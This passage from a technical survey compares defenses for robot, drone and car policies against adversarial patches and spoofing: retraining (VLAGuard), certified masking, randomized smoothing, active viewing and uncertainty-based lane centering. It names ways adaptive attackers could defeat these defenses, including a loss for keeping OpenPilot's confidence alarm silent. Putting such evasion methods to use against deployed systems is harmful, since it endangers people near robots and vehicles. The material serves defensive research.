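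In LIBERO, VASA made the original OpenVLA fail in every run. Yin and Zhang then optimized VASA again with access to the defended encoder, and the defended model failed in 25.9% of runs, compared with 23.3% with no patch. Removing *L*attention raised the failure rate under attack to 87.5%, and removing *L*feature raised it to 44.4%. Removing *L*time raised it only to 28.6%, so that term contributes little.

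A fully informed attacker surprisingly gains only 2.6 points, but the test is incomplete. Yin and Zhang re-optimized VASA, which tries to draw attention to the patch, the same effect the defense trains against. An attacker could instead compute gradients through the whole defended model and push the actions away from the correct ones, as UADA does. The defended model did resist UADA patches, with 25.0% failures, but the paper doesn't describe re-optimizing those patches.

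*VLAGuard*'s simulated comparison with EDPA's defense is unreliable. Several of its figures match those that Xu and colleagues published but appear under a different attack. For instance, Xu and colleagues report a 43.9% failure rate on the Object suite for UPA, but *VLAGuard* lists it under UADA. For EDPA on the same suite, Xu and colleagues report 58.6% and *VLAGuard* reports 99.8%.

The tests on a real PiPER arm don't depend on those figures. Yin and Zhang ran 100 trials of each task in each condition and varied the camera view, target position and surrounding objects. The table gives success rates.

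| Task | Original, no patch | Original, VASA | EDPA's defense, VASA | VLAGuard, VASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79% | 28% | 50% | 76% |
| Open a drawer | 75% | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| Sort a cube | 70% | 24% | 43% | 66% |
| Pour liquid | 68% | 24% | 36% | 64% |
| Stack cubes | 66% | 14% | 29% | 61% |
| Average | 71.6% | 23.0% | 40.6% | 67.4% |

The 2,000 trials are ten times as many as in AttackVLA. The remaining 4.2-point gap between the defended and undisturbed conditions could be due to chance. The experiment didn't test an ordinary printed picture or the defended policy without a patch. A figure caption says the defended policy faced "the same attack" as the original, so it is unclear whether the printed patch was made for the defended policy or reused from the attack on the undefended one.

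### Curriculum training against GPS spoofing

Retraining can also protect policies that receive positions instead of images. Panda and colleagues trained the drone policy that kept reaching its goal under a false GPS offset by building up the disturbance in stages:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning while an adversary controls a tenth of each action.
2. Disturb the drone's observations with gradient steps, up to a limit ε.
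3. Adjust the policy's critic, which estimates future reward, until its errors on disturbed observations are distributed as they were at the previous stage.
4. Update the policy with the adjusted critic, then raise ε by 0.25 and repeat, going from 2 up to 5.

The error in step 3 is the temporal-difference error

*δ* = *r* + γ · *Q*( *o′*, π(*o′*) ) − *Q*( *o*, *a* )

where *Q* is the critic's estimate for an observation and action, and *o′* is the next observation. It is the difference between the critic's prediction and a better estimate available one step later. To compare two batches of errors, the method sorts each batch and averages the differences between entries of equal rank. Errors of 1, 2 and 6 differ from errors of 2, 3 and 4 by (1 + 1 + 2) / 3, or about 1.3. Panda and colleagues reason that any attack on observations eventually corrupts these estimates, so keeping them stable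 should help against attacks that the training never included.

Under an attack that pushed the drone's reported position away from the nearest aircraft, the curriculum policy needed up to 22% fewer steps (in the median) than the best existing robust policy. Training took 2.35 hours on one graphics card, and the method adds no computation in flight. It comes with a proof that the loss of reward stays bounded if the errors under a new attack resemble those of the last training stage, but an operator can't check that condition before the attack.

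The spoofer in these tests didn't know the policy. An adaptive attacker would search for the false positions that mislead this policy, as Jung and colleagues did with their policy. The ANYmal robot's retrained walking policy passed a stricter test of this kind, in which new adversaries trained against it could not make it fall.

### What masking can guarantee

Retraining leaves open whether a cleverer attack exists. A certificate rules out every attack within a stated limit. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies image classifiers against one patch of a known maximum size. It covers parts of the image with blank masks, chosen so that some mask hides the patch wherever it is. For a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough. The classification then works as follows:

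1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask to it. If all of these answers agree with that mask's answer, return it.
3. If no mask passes, return the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to images that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when there is no patch. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the mask that hides it still gives the right answer, because the classifier receives the same input as it would without the patch. A unanimous first round must therefore be right. A wrong answer can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the right answer is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch passes the second round and the method returns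 the right answer.

Applying a certified masking defense to a policy is harder than applying it to a classifier. Steering angles from two masked images almost never match exactly, so the designer has to decide how large a difference still counts as agreement. A mask that covers 8% of the image may hide the gripper or the object it reaches for. The certificate also holds only up to a fixed patch size, and a patch looks larger as the agent approaches it. One that fills 2% of the image from 4 meters away fills about 8% from 2 meters, where the certificate no longer applies.

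### From one frame to a whole run

A certificate for one frame guarantees that the patch can't change the action at that moment. If a deterministic policy has a certificate at every frame of its normal run, the patch can't change the run, because the robot starts in its usual place and each certified action takes it to the usual next one.

One missing certificate breaks this chain. If the patch changes a single action, the robot may reach a state that the normal run never visited, and the later certificates apply to images it will no longer receive. If each frame independently has a 99% chance of being certified, a run of 220 steps, the shortest limit in the LIBERO tests, is fully certified only 11% of the time. At 99.9% per frame, this rises to 80%. Runs that aren't fully certified may still succeed, since a robot can recover from a wrong action, but their success isn't guaranteed.

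Randomized smoothing can certify the run as a whole. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. The noise makes small deliberate changes hard to distinguish from chance. If the noisy policy reaches a chosen total reward with probability *p* when nobody attacks it, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

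Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B* / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *B* limits the Euclidean size of all the attacker's changes over the run taken together. The guarantee holds even if the attacker adapts to what the agent does.

The limit is too small to cover patches. With *p* = 0.95 and σ = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the guaranteed probability falls to one half when *B* is 0.41. The patch in the earlier calculation had a size of 43 in a single frame.

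Smoothing suits position readings better because they contain far fewer numbers than camera images. If the drone still succeeded 95% of the time (the same *p*) with 5 meters of noise added to each GPS reading, smoothing would guarantee at least a one-half chance of success over 100 readings against a steady offset of up to 0.8 meters. An offset of 5 meters would be far outside that guarantee.

### Moving the camera to look again

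Agents that can move have a defense that a fixed classifier lacks. A household robot gets extra views of an object just by walking around, as in the television tests described earlier. *Embodied Active Defense*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), presents a system that chooses such views deliberately. (This is not the team that removed patches in the middle of a run.)

The system, EAD, consists of a perception model and a movement policy. The perception model combines each new image with a memory of the previous ones and gives its current answer, such as whose face is in view. The movement policy then turns the camera. In theory, the best next move is the one with the largest

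*H*(*y* | *b*) − *H*(*y* | *b*, *o*)

where *H* is the uncertainty about the answer *y*, *b* is the memory so far and *o* is the new image. The difference is the amount of uncertainty that the new view removes. Wu and colleagues trained both parts together with a renderer that provides gradients. Their training patches were random noise, so the system never learned the look of any particular attack.

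The defense was tested mainly on face recognition in simulation, against a patch shaped like a pair of glasses that covered 8% of the image. The attacker wanted the system either to fail to identify the person or to mistake them for someone else. The table gives success rates for adaptive attacks on 100 pairs of faces. LGS smooths out sharp local detail, and SAC tries to find the patch and remove it.

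| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Identity missed | Taken for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| LGS | 83.5% | 78.9% | 38.4% |
| SAC | 86.8% | 65.2% | 48.0% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 22.1% | 8.3% |

The adaptive attack behind the EAD figures averages over random camera movements, because computing gradients through all the steps takes a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues also ran the full computation, and it did worse, with 15.8% and 7.3%, although exact gradients should work at least as well as approximate ones. They suggest that the gradients vanished or exploded, in which case an attack with a better optimizer might beat all of these figures.

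EAD's protection doesn't come from extra views alone. Against a patch optimized for many viewpoints, a conventional system that combined randomly chosen views took the person for someone else in 76.8% of cases, compared with 7.2% for EAD. Larger patches weaken the defense, and the share of missed identities under the same attack rose from 13.7% to 34.8% when the patch grew from 8% to 12% of the image.

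EAD also helped an object detector, though less, in 360 CARLA scenes with patches on billboards. The detector's score, which combines missed and false detections, was 46.6 without an attack. Three attacks lowered it to between 30.6 and 34.2, and EAD raised it to about 39 in each case.

The system takes up to four views per decision. Its computing time of 11.5 milliseconds is modest but excludes the time to move the camera. An arm that took four views before every action would turn a 220-step run into 880 steps, so a robot would have to save the extra views for moments when it is uncertain. In training for object detection, the camera could also turn up to 90 degrees to either side, which a fixed windshield camera can't do.

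The successor, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), learns the movements by reinforcement learning. It no longer needs a differentiable renderer, and it plans over several steps instead of choosing the view that helps most right away. Both systems protect a perception model, but a control policy would also have to make progress on its task while looking around.

### When lane centering loses confidence

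A car can't circle a suspicious patch on the road, but it can become more cautious. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, modified OpenPilot to do this. They noticed that the confidence score of its lane detector drops sharply as the car approaches a dirt patch of the kind described earlier, but stays steady on a clean road. When the score falls below a threshold, the modified system does the following:

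1. It estimates how uncertain each point of the lane lines is.
2. It moves both lines inward by that uncertainty, which grows with distance, so the area it treats as safe narrows to a triangle ahead of the car.
3. It plans a path between these lines and gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty.
4. It reuses the most confident output of the last 0.35 seconds.
5. It brakes hard until the car reaches a low speed.

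The uncertainty in step 1 is the sum of two variances. The first is the network's own estimate of the noise in the image. The second is the variance of the network's outputs over 20 runs, each with a random fifth of its connections switched off. Even with the repeated runs, the system processes about 20 images per second.

In closed-loop simulation at 20 meters per second, the original OpenPilot drifted 0.8 to 1.2 meters sideways, enough to leave a highway lane. The modified version drifted 0.1 to 0.4 meters and stayed in its lane. The modification reduced drift by 55% to 91% when Jiao and colleagues varied the patch's position and how much of it was patterned.

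The attacker in these tests used patches optimized against the original system. Because the alarm depends on a score from the network under attack, an adaptive attacker could optimize the patch to keep that score above the threshold *c*min, for example by maximizing

Σₜ Σ_*d* *ρₜ′*(*d*) − λ · Σₜ max( 0, *c*min − *c*ₜ )

where the first part is the original attack on the planned path and *c*ₜ is the confidence at frame *t*. The attack might become weaker under this extra condition, but nobody in the study measured by how much. An attacker who only wants to cause a rear-end collision has an easier job, since a patch that lowers the confidence is enough to make the car brake hard.

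### Cross-checks and hard limits

A detector can use a second sensor to check for an attack without relying on the attacked network. For example, a printed patch changes the camera image but not the lidar scan. The detector in *AD²* similarly compares neighboring cameras. But when two sensors disagree, the comparison alone doesn't reveal which one is wrong. Under the FusionRipper attack, Apollo's filter rejected the correct lidar positions. Checks over time have the same weakness. Some production cars remember signs they have detected, which helps against stickers that hide a sign but would also preserve a false one.

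Limits on speed and force apply to the command after the policy has chosen it, so they need no detector and hold however badly a patch misleads the policy. If a controller caps an arm's speed at 0.25 meters per second, the arm can move at most 10 centimeters during one of OpenVLA-OFT's 0.4-second action chunks. Halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Capping grip force limits the damage from a wrong grasp.

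Such limits reduce the harm, but the task still fails. The backdoored TurtleBot3 often did what the attacker wanted even with all of its limits switched on.

### Coverage, cost and delay

| Defense | Threats covered | Loss without an attack | Delay | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Disturbances similar to those in training | 0.1 to 1.5 points more failures for OpenVLA | None | 2,000 arm trials for VLAGuard; a few tests on the ANYmal robot |
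| Certificates | Every attack up to a fixed size | Depends on how well the model handles masks or noise | 36 or more model runs per decision for masking, almost none for smoothing | None for the two methods described |
| Looking again | Patches that lose their effect from some viewpoints | None in face recognition | Up to three extra views | None |
| Detecting | Attacks that lower confidence or make sensors disagree | Possible needless braking | 20 model runs per image for lane centering | None for lane centering |
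| Limiting speed and force | Harm from any cause | Slower work | None beyond the slower motion | Yes, on the TurtleBot3 |

Designers can combine these defenses, and limiting the agent's speed gives the slower ones time to run. If a model needs 0.05 seconds per image, processing 36 masked copies one after another takes 1.8 seconds. In that time, a car at 60 km/h travels 30 meters, while a robot arm at 0.25 meters per second moves 0.45 meters. Masking and repeated views are therefore more practical for slow indoor robots than for cars, unless the computer can process the copies in parallel.
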